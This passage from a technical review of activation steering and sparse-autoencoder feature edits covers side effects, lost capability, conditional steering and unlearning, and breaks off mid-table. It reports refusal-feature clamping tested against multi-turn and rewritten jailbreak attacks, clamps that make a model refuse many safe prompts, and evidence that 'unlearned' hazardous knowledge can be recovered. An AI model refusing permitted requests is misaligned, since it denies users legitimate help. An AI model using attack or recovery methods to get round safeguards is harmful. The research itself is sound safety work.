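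Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Most of the changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A developer who steers for one trait should therefore probably check first whether the model has become more long-winded.

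Cosine similarity between directions predicted side effects poorly, though it would have been a convenient warning sign because it can be computed without running the model. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not help predict which edits would change refusal.

Side effects often run in only one direction, and those that run both ways can have opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

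Ong and colleagues did better by treating the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text they learn a vector rⱼ that recognises behaviour j in a later layer, and a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, the predicted side effect on behaviour j is

(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

This formula got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the largest predicted effects, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and a list of those identified the largest effects more accurately than the formula did. The formula could help a developer decide what to test, but it can't replace the tests because it got at least a fifth of the signs wrong.

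### Can a feature's own statistics give a warning?

Those forecasts concern directions built from examples. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) covers SAE features instead. Duan steered four models, using 300 features from each, and measured two things.

Stability is how consistently a feature changes the output. For each text, Duan records the change that steering makes to the model's scores for all possible next tokens. If Δᵢ is the change for text i, Δ̄ is the average change and n is the number of texts, then

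stability = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

A value of 1 means that steering pushes the scores in the same direction every time. The main tests ignore the sign of each cosine. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores. It is a rough measure because some of those features ought to change. For example, steering a model towards Paris will probably also make a feature for France more active.

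Duan then tried to predict both quantities from statistics that take little compute and don't require steering. These include how often a feature activates, which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores. They also include crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its closest neighbours in the dictionary. A regression on these statistics predicted the number of disturbed features with a rank correlation of 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia 70M and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

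To test the predictions, Duan used them to pick new features that should steer cleanly and others that should not, then compared the two groups on fresh text.

| Model | Best single predictors | Features predicted to be clean, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | More stable (0.61 against 0.54), 13% less collateral spread |
| Pythia 70M | Crowding for stability, effect on next-token scores for spread | More stable (0.88 against 0.80), no clear difference in spread |
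| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the encoder's weight vector, for stability | No more stable, 4% less spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Length of the decoder direction for stability, effect on next-token scores for spread | No clear difference in stability, 26% less spread |

No single statistic works in all four cases, probably because the SAE dictionaries differ so much. The GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries have the most crowded directions, so crowding is more informative there. Gemma's directions are less crowded, but many more of its features are active together. In Llama's dictionary, features differ most in how strongly they affect the next-token scores. These explanations are tentative because they were made after the fact and the four cases differ in both the model and the type of SAE.

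Results differed even between SAEs for the same model. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as large, the statistics still predicted side effects, but using them to choose features now improved stability instead of collateral spread. A developer would therefore have to steer with a few hundred features and fit a new regression for each SAE.

The low steering strength is another reason for caution. Duan added one unit of each feature's direction, at the last token only. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed much stronger steering in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although they used other layers and a different SAE for Llama. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread had already faded when Duan doubled the strength. A feature with few side effects at low strength could therefore have more at the strength a repair requires.

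### Building a cleaner steering vector

A developer could try to build a better steering direction instead of searching for a clean feature. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) presents one such method, SAE-Targeted Steering, which uses the sparse autoencoder (SAE) mainly to measure what steering does.

To measure the side effects of a steering vector, researchers have generated text with the steered model, run that text through the unsteered model and recorded which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more or less active than usual. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, for example, activates on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

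The researchers repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear map from a steering vector x to its predicted effects ŷ on all 16,384 features:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, is the direction that raises feature j fastest according to the map. The vector b contains the effects that the map predicts regardless of direction, so it captures what steering tends to do in general. To target feature j, they compute

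s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length 1. The first term pushes towards the wanted feature, and the second pushes against the general side effects. Nothing in the formula removes a side effect specific to feature j, such as a link between gender and age.

The researchers tested SAE-Targeted Steering by steering Gemma 2 2B towards nine themes, including London, weddings and anger. A judge model rated how well the text matched the theme and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each theme, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.36, compared with 0.22 for differences in average activations and 0.13 for plain SAE features. The score for London improved most, from 0.006 with the plain feature to 0.538. When the researchers set the strength of the London vector too high, the model wrote only about fashion shows and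 art exhibitions in London.

The new vectors clearly steer better, but the scores don't show whether they change other behaviour. Goyal and Daumé list the study among those that checked only coherence. A model steered towards weddings could write coherently and still have become more biased or easier to jailbreak. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* cites a 2025 successor to the method, FGAA, which combines the learned map with directions drawn from contrasting datasets.

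### Fine-tuning on the same tests

Researchers have compared feature steering and fine-tuning on the same side-effect measures at least twice, with opposite results.

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) looked for SAE features whose activations correlated with correct answers, and steered Gemma 2 2B with one such feature from each layer. This raised the model's MMLU score from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning raised it slightly more, to 55.8%, but introduced far more new mistakes. Steering changed 879 answers and made 21% of them wrong (roughly 185), while fine-tuning changed 2,724 and made 41% of them wrong (roughly 1,100).

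This is the best evidence so far that feature edits can be more precise than fine-tuning. But all those answers came from the test that both methods were meant to improve. Cho and colleagues also applied features chosen for one test to other tests, and most of the scores rose. But one set, chosen for BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them, lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 14.0% to 11.0%. To find out which method does less damage elsewhere, researchers would need to run the fine-tuned model on those other tests too.

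Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, not including SAE-Targeted Steering. They used the AxBench task, in which a model has to work a concept into its replies, and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness, refusal and resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 9B. Each figure is the change in a score that runs from 0 to 2, and the last column is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

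| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts only) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| SAE feature matched to the concept | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA added four times as much of the concept as the SAE features did, with less damage to relevance and fluency, but its loss of relevance nearly tripled outside English. When Yang and colleagues averaged all eleven side-effect measures, no steering method expressed the concept more than prompting did without also causing more damage.

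The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAE features, because nobody had checked that each feature steered well and the same steering strength had to be used for every concept. The task also requires some loss of relevance, since the fine-tuning examples include the concept whether or not it suits the question.

A fairer test would repair one fault by the same amount with each method, for example by narrowing the hiring gap to 1 percentage point with a feature edit and with LoRA. Researchers could then give both models Anthropic's questions about age, abortion and immigration, along with some about heart attacks. The repairs should be equal in size because stronger steering generally causes more side effects, so a method can look precise only because it has changed the model very little.

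## Loss of general capability

A feature edit can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to change. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model refused dangerous requests far more often. But at the stronger of their two settings, its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics also fell by about half.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

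To find the feature, the researchers asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and they listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each of these to 12 in turn and gave the model 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a mix of safe and unsafe requests, many disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Clamping feature 22373 produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, so they used it in their main experiments. They chose a clamp value of 10 as a compromise and 12 for uses where safety matters most.

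| | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe Wild Guard prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses safe Wild Guard prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Gives in to a persistent attacker | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The attacker in the third row is another model, GPT-4o, which starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Clamping the feature clearly helps against this attack, even though the researchers found the feature from one refusal of a blunt request.

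Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 seems to do more harm than good. It increases refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points, but it also increases refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowers the mathematics score by 34 points. In one mathematics question, a building has 15 floors with eight units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, although the building has only 120.

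Feature 20528, the runner-up in the search, might have been a better choice. Also clamped to 12, it made the model refuse 79.1% of unsafe prompts and only 19.5% of safe ones, and left the GSM8K score at 76.9%. The MMLU score still fell to 57.5%, but a developer who ranked features by the gap between the two refusal rates would have picked this one.

In a revised version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to refuse people who kept trying to get around its safety rules. The model's MMLU score stayed at 68.0%. A system prompt relies on the model obeying it, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent, but it is an obvious thing to try before accepting a loss of 10 points or more.

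The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where a weak clamp did much less harm to general capability. Clamping one feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 72.8%, and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K rose slightly. At a clamp of 3, however, GSM8K fell from 78.9% to 7.1%.

Weak clamps may not stop a determined attacker, though. In one test, another model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to get Phi-3 Mini to comply. These attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time without steering, 86.9% with the refusal feature clamped to 4, and 10.0% with it clamped to 12. Clamping to 12 also halved the model's exam marks, while the settings that left its abilities intact did little against this attack.

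### The cost in a larger model

Phi-3 Mini has under 4 billion parameters, and larger models might cope better. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain description of a behaviour into a set of feature edits. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature. The researchers steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

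Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost less, but 12 points is still a lot to lose for a change of tone. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the tag meant to mark it.

Prompting for the same styles did not lower accuracy in either model. However, this comparison overstates prompting's advantage, because the prompts hardly changed the larger model's style. Its average score for showing the requested behaviour rose from 3.09 to 3.11 out of 5 with a prompt and to 3.57 with Auto Steer.

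The damage also varied greatly between styles. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

### Why unrelated abilities suffer

Steering Phi-3 Mini lowered its score on every MMLU subject, including high-school world history, where it fell from 81.4% to 27.0%. Over-refusal does not explain these losses, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks. The steered model answered badly, and it chose option C far more often than any other.

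In the first version of the paper, the researchers also clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Benchmark scores fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The model also wrongly credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". The drop in scores is therefore not specific to steering that makes the model safer.

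The size of the change to the activations probably explains much of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 lowered MMLU by about 1 point, whereas clamping at 10 lowered it by 10 points. This suggests that the feature's usual value on exam questions is below 0.1, so a clamp of 10 would be more than a hundred times the usual value. Later layers were presumably rarely trained on such inputs. This explanation also fits Anthropic's finding that 29 quite different features of Claude 3 Sonnet all had the same usable range.

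*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a geometric version of this idea. A model may represent a concept as a curved surface, with each SAE feature covering only a small patch. If it arranged the months in a circle, for example, pushing hard along the January direction would move the activations off the circle instead of around it, to a point that matches no month.

But the size of the change to the activations can't fully explain the loss. The directions in O'Brien and colleagues' SAE all have a length of 1, so where the two refusal features are normally inactive, clamping either one to 12 moves the activations equally far. Yet clamping one cut the GSM8K score to 35.6%, while clamping the other cut it only to 76.9%. The first feature's direction presumably overlaps more with whatever the model uses for arithmetic. Yang and colleagues found further evidence of such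 overlap. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on unrelated tests, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. If steering only added noise, its direction should not matter.

A poor SAE is a less convincing explanation for the loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues added the reconstruction error back after each clamp and found that passing activations through the SAE without steering barely affected accuracy. Steering without an SAE can be just as damaging. In *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), steering with a difference between average activations cut Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 75.5% to 57.7% and Mistral 7B's from 64.1% to 51.2%.

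Steering with SAE features can still reduce accuracy if the wrong features are used. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steered CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using features selected for each image with an SAE. Accuracy fell substantially on some image sets that the SAE reconstructed poorly, including one of aircraft. Skipping the steering whenever the reconstruction was poor brought accuracy back towards its original level.

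When a model is steered at every token, the damage can build up over a long answer. If each steered token had a 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a one-token answer would stay on course 99% of the time, but a 100-token solution would do so only 37% of the time. This may explain why Llama 3.1 8B's score collapsed so suddenly on GSM8K, which requires worked solutions. Raising the clamp on one feature from 2.5 to 3 cut its GSM8K score from 60.7% to 7.1%, but its MMLU score only from 59.1% to 53.1%. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since steering Phi-3 Mini with its runner-up feature lowered its MMLU score by more points than its GSM8K score.

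*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared steering at all tokens with steering only at the last token of the prompt. Steering at every token with the best rival methods made MMLU performance collapse and produced fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The paper's own method preserved most of the model's ability even when applied at every token.

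Steering does not always cause a large loss of capability. Goyal and Daumé found that partial orthogonalisation, which removes a component of the activations, changed MMLU scores by at most 2 points in each of four models. In the same experiment, a supervised steering vector, which adds a trained direction, lowered Qwen 7B's score by 29 points. Removal is limited by how much of the component is present, whereas a developer can add as much of a direction as they like. Karvonen and Marks's hiring fix also shifted the activations by a limited amount, and it lowered MMLU scores only slightly.

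### Steering only when it is needed

The main way to limit the loss of capability is conditional steering, which steers the model only on the prompts that need it. O'Brien and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a separate classifier checks each prompt and switches on the clamp only if it classifies the prompt as unsafe. The model is unchanged on every other prompt.

If steering is applied only to prompts that a classifier flags as harmful, the average loss of capability on harmless prompts is the loss from steering multiplied by the classifier's false-alarm rate. Clamping the feature at 12 lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by 33 points, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the questions would reduce the loss to about 1.6 points.

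This remedy is slightly odd for refusal, because a developer who already has a classifier that recognises unsafe prompts could just return a standard refusal without steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on prompts where the classifier is uncertain, which makes more sense. They also point out that a jailbreak can fool the classifier, in which case the clamp would not protect the model.

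Using the feature itself as the trigger would be neater. The multiplication experiment effectively tested this, since multiplying a feature amplifies it most where it is already active, but the results were poor. With a factor of 250, Phi-3 Mini refused 55.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 21.6% for the original model. These prompts include harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The MMLU score fell to 43.7%, and refusals of unsafe prompts did not rise. The feature evidently has small values on a lot of ordinary text, and a large factor makes them large.

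*GAPS* (2026) tested two existing methods for removing a concept from a model's output, both of which use a gate to turn steering on or off at each token. In Gemma 3 4B, both methods kept the MMLU score close to its original level at most steering strengths, while steering at every token lowered it sharply at high strengths. In Qwen3 1.7B, the gates helped less, and at high strengths one of them did worse than steering at every token. Adding a second gate, which selects the dimensions of the activation vector to change, preserved more of Qwen's ability at low and moderate strengths.

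The best evidence from a large model comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, which steers Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty and compassion. It compares a fixed push at every token with two selective methods, which decide which tokens to correct using a boundary between, for example, honest and dishonest text. The fixed push did the most damage and made the model collapse at high strengths. One selective method stayed within about 3 MMLU points of the original model at every strength tested. The other lost 16 points when steering towards honesty, because neutral text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and the method kept correcting it.

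None of these directions came from an SAE, but the findings should also apply to directions that do. Conditional steering can preserve nearly all of a model's general ability if the condition is accurate, but an inaccurate condition can reduce it about as much as Auto Steer did.

The hiring fault should be a fairly easy case, since prompts that contain a résumé and a job description are easy to recognise. Restricting the edit to those prompts would leave answers about heart attacks unchanged, but it would not protect the model's ability to read résumés, which is what the employer is paying for. Comparing candidates fairly takes all of that ability while the clamp is on, whereas refusing a prompt takes hardly any. For a fix that has to preserve this ability, a developer has to measure the loss on the steered prompts themselves, and MMLU is of little help there.

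The condition also makes the fix harder to understand. It adds a classifier or learned boundary that may be as opaque as a fine-tuning patch, and predicting the model's behaviour requires knowing when the condition will be met.

### The cost of fine-tuning for the same behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues compared the clamp with a system prompt and with attention steering, which makes the model attend more closely to chosen words in its prompt. Neither comparison shows how much general capability Phi-3 Mini would have lost if it had been trained to refuse as often. Yang and colleagues measured both steering and fine-tuning, but on adding a concept to replies rather than on refusing.

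In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model than the Gemma 2 9B discussed in the last section, Yang and colleagues found that LoRA raised the concept score by 1.08 points out of 2 and lowered the relevance of the replies by 0.30. Steering with a difference between averages raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. For each point of concept gained, steering lost about three times as much relevance as LoRA. It also lowered fluency by 0.26 points, compared with 0.03 for LoRA. SAE features don't appear in this comparison because they left out methods whose overall improvement was below 0.1.

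Full fine-tuning had worse side effects than LoRA. It raised the concept score by 1.17 but lowered relevance by 0.68, though it was tested on only 13 concepts instead of 50. The choice of fine-tuning method therefore matters a good deal, as does the choice of steering method. Trained steering methods did better than those that take a direction directly from averages or an SAE, probably because training penalises directions that make replies worse.

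These scores measure whether replies stay on topic and read well, not whether the model can pass an exam. Cho and colleagues compared the two methods on an exam, MMLU, but both methods were meant to raise the model's score on it. A developer choosing between a clamp and a LoRA patch for refusal would still have to test both.

Conditional steering gives feature edits no advantage in this comparison, because a developer can also switch on a LoRA patch only for the prompts that a classifier flags.

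## Whether ablating a feature removes what the model knows

Developers sometimes want to remove a capability from a model, such as the ability to give dangerous information about biological weapons or recite a copyrighted novel. Researchers call this unlearning. Ablating the features for a subject is one possible method, but it may stop the model from answering questions about the subject without removing the information.

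Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget Harry Potter. Afterwards, the model can't state Harry's middle name, but it may still pick "James" from a list of four names. If it does, the developer has changed the model's behaviour without removing the knowledge. If the model fails the multiple-choice question too, the knowledge may be hidden (still inside the model but no longer reaching the output), or it may be gone.

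Asking a question in another form shows whether the ablation has stopped only the behaviour. To tell whether the knowledge is hidden or deleted, researchers have to intervene on the model. They can restore the suppressed activations, or train the model a little more on related text that leaves out the answers. If the model then answers correctly, it probably had most of the knowledge all along. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better attempt might succeed.

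Ablating an SAE feature can't delete knowledge in the strict sense, since it leaves the weights unchanged. It may not even hide the knowledge completely. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing features can't change the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Gender in a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used ablation to stop a classifier from relying on gender. They trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could do equally well by recognising either profession or gender. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before the ablation, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%, so it had mostly learned gender.

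Their remedy, SHIFT, doesn't need balanced training data. The researchers estimated which 67 SAE features of the underlying model, Pythia 70M, contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. They read the passages that activated each feature and looked at the words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

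| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The features' interpretability helped. The researchers also used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablating those gave the same 88.5%. Doing the same with neurons gave only 75.5%.

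The retrained classifier didn't go back to using gender, even though gender still perfectly predicted the right answer in its training data. The ablation evidently made gender harder for the classifier to use than profession, but it may not have removed the information. Testing this would require training a new classifier to predict gender from the ablated activations.

Critics later showed that the test was too easy, because biographies are full of words like "she" and "Mr", and a method that only removed those words would do well. When the critics ablated ten features found immediately after the embedding, before the model's first layer, accuracy reached 85.6%, almost as high as with all 55. They also deleted gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on what was left, without an SAE. It scored 86.5% using the same layer as the original study and 93.7%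 using an earlier one.

The critics concluded only that this dataset couldn't show whether SHIFT was a good method. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). The objection matters for the hiring fault because a college affiliation alone was enough to bring racial bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and removing features for individual words would not have prevented that.

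### Biology questions in Gemma

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge rather than a bias. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, got 44% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing. To be sure the model knew an answer, the researchers tested each question with its four options in all 24 orders and kept only the 172 questions it got right every time.

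They began with a single feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Whenever the feature was active, they clamped it to a fixed value:

| Clamp value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Still the right answer, with a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer becomes less likely and one wrong answer more likely |
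| About −18 to −20 | The wrong answer, with a probability above 99% |

Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, perhaps because other features still contribute along the same direction. If the feature's activation is 5, clamping it at −20 moves the activations five times as far as clamping it at zero, so the edit that worked was mostly a push in the opposite direction.

The clamp was fairly precise, since scores on unrelated exam questions didn't fall until it went beyond −30. But the model was almost certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the fact should be unsure which of the four answers is right. When the options were reordered, it still gave the right answer in 5 of the 24 possible orders, about what guessing would produce. For other questions and features, the clamp worked in anywhere from 2 to all 24 orders.

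Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the feature's direction mattered. They used the chosen features' activations to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of other features picked at random. This worked much less well and did more damage in the newer Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well as the original method in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the features may only have detected biology questions, with any large push being enough to spoil the answer.

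To remove more of the subject, the researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 features of Gemma 2 2B at once. They chose features that were often active on biology papers and rarely active on Wikipedia text. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that minimises

‖h(F) − cu‖² + α‖h(R) − h₀(R)‖²

Here F is text about the subject to forget and R is ordinary text to retain. The vector h is the activation of the model being trained, h₀ is the activation of the original model, and u is a random direction. The constant c sets how far training pushes the activations, and α balances the two terms. Training replaces the activations on biology text with a meaningless vector and keeps those on other text close to the original model's.

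Clamping features and RMU could lower the biology score by similar amounts. Clamping did more harm to the model's performance on unrelated exam questions, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text. After RMU, the original Gemma 2B chose option A for 62% of the questions rather than guessing evenly among the options.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the methods of intervening on them would have to improve a great deal for this kind of unlearning to work. They also acknowledged that the knowledge was still in the weights. Negative clamping has nonetheless become a common way to evaluate SAEs. For example, *AbsTopK* (2025) reports how far clamping can lower the WMDP-Bio score while keeping MMLU accuracy above 0.99.

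### Clamping only when the prompt is about biology

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, replied that the clamp had been acting at the wrong times. In the earlier experiments, it acted on any token where a chosen feature was active, even if the text had nothing to do with biology. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, decides once for the whole prompt whether to clamp.

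It first gives each feature a score:

mean squared activation on text to forget / mean squared activation on text to retain

It keeps the top 5% of features by this score, then narrows these to the 20 or so most active on the text to forget. For each prompt, it calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. If the share is higher than in 95% of ordinary passages, it clamps all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also proposes a conditional clamp.

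Muhamed and colleagues tuned each method to remove as much knowledge as possible while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated exam questions. They tested removal only on questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices, so the original model scores 100%.

| Method | Biology questions still right | Unrelated exam questions still right |
|---|---|---|
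| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The new method brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the improvement comes from the trigger. Without it, strongly clamping the same kind of features also suppressed the biology answers but lowered exam scores.

The result is weaker evidence of precision than it seems, because none of the unrelated questions tested ordinary biology. They covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. The researchers chose features by contrasting biology papers with Wikipedia, which would tend to find features for biology in general. They also got good results from 20 features that they found by searching the public labels for "Biology". An ordinary biology question, such as one from a student about photosynthesis, might well trigger the clamp.

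The size of the clamp suggests that it disrupts the model as a whole rather than removing specific knowledge. In some experiments, the researchers clamped 20 features to −500. If the features' directions are nearly at right angles, this moves the activations by about 2,200 units. Based on Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures, that is roughly three times the typical length of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors at layer 20. This clamp acts at layer 3, where the vectors are usually shorter. The model could probably answer very little in that state.

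A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the knowledge remains. Muhamed and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on a collection of news articles and then tried to make it forget them. Dynamic SAE Guardrails cut the model's score on questions about the articles by 98.5%, but reduced its ability to reproduce their wording by only 44.2%. RMU cut reproduction by 54.6% and the question score by only 9.8%, so which method looks more effective depends on the measure used.

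The method did have a clear advantage when the researchers removed four sets of articles one after another. It continued to work well, while the fine-tuning methods damaged the model more with each request. This is some of the best evidence that feature edits could suit a company with many fixes to maintain, because each new request changes only the list of features and the trigger and leaves the weights as they were.

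Further training on the forgotten subject quickly undid RMU. It weakened the guardrail more slowly, and keeping the clamp on during that training delayed the recovery further. All of this assumes that the developer runs the model and controls the clamp. Plain clamping did worse than RMU on cybersecurity questions disguised by jailbreaks, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. Their own fine-tuning method let through 2.83% less than RMU and 13.59% less than the clamp.

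### A model that stops writing French

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes a single feature of Gemma 3 that is specific to French. Ablating this feature by setting it to zero suppressed the model's French output, but the model still understood French and its MMLU performance was intact. The paper concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

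This probably worked where zeroing the biology feature failed because a model writing in French selects the language again at every token, and one feature could plausibly control most of that selection. Recalling a fact about bats and bacteria uses many features and weights, so removing one feature makes little difference.

Earlier work on a smaller model is consistent with this. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) suppressed features for one language at a time in Llama 3.2 1B. This changed how well the model predicted text but didn't reliably affect its accuracy on a multilingual test of identifying what pronouns refer to. Suppressing the features at every layer sometimes did more damage, including in other languages.

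A shallow edit suits some faults. If a customer service model keeps switching to French, the company wants it to stop but still understand customers who write in French. This kind of edit would be a poor way to protect a secret, because the information would still be in the model.

### Putting the features back

The French study raises the possibility that fine-tuning is just as shallow. Jang, Lee and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026). In their terms, information about a class of images is deleted if it is gone from every layer, and suppressed if it remains in the middle layers but no longer affects the output.

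They took a vision model, used 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, such as birds, and then tried to bring the class back. An SAE supplied the features that best distinguished birds from other images. Ablating these in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and hardly affected other classes. The researchers then ran the same image through the original and the unlearned model and changed each bird feature in the unlearned one to

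u + 10(o − u)

where u is its value in the unlearned model and o its value in the original.

Eight of the 12 methods failed the test on both sets of images, meaning that accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 80% after restoration at one or more layers. For one method, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten class, restoration raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. Restoration also raised accuracy from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6% after fine-tuning the pretrained model again without any bird pictures. Jang and colleagues explain that the model had already learned about birds in its original pretraining. A method called EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, stayed at 0%, and they count this as deletion.

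The test can overstate or understate how much knowledge remains. If a feature's value was 3 in the original model and is 1 now, the formula sets it to 21 rather than restoring it to 3. This steers the model strongly towards "bird" using information from the original model, which may account for some of the recovered accuracy. If unlearning left a feature unchanged, o equals u and the formula changes nothing, so the preserved knowledge would look deleted. This could affect EU-K, which resets only the last layers of a network, because the test can't detect anything at a layer before the reset.

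### Fine-tuning by the same standard

The evidence from language models is stronger. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to erase 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, golf and the Second World War. The methods they tested included RMU and CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress chosen SAE features. They asked questions about each concept in two forms, then trained the edited model further on passages about the concept that didn't contain the answers.

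| Model and method | Right in its own words | Right from four options | Right from four options after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 67.1% | 84.4% | – |
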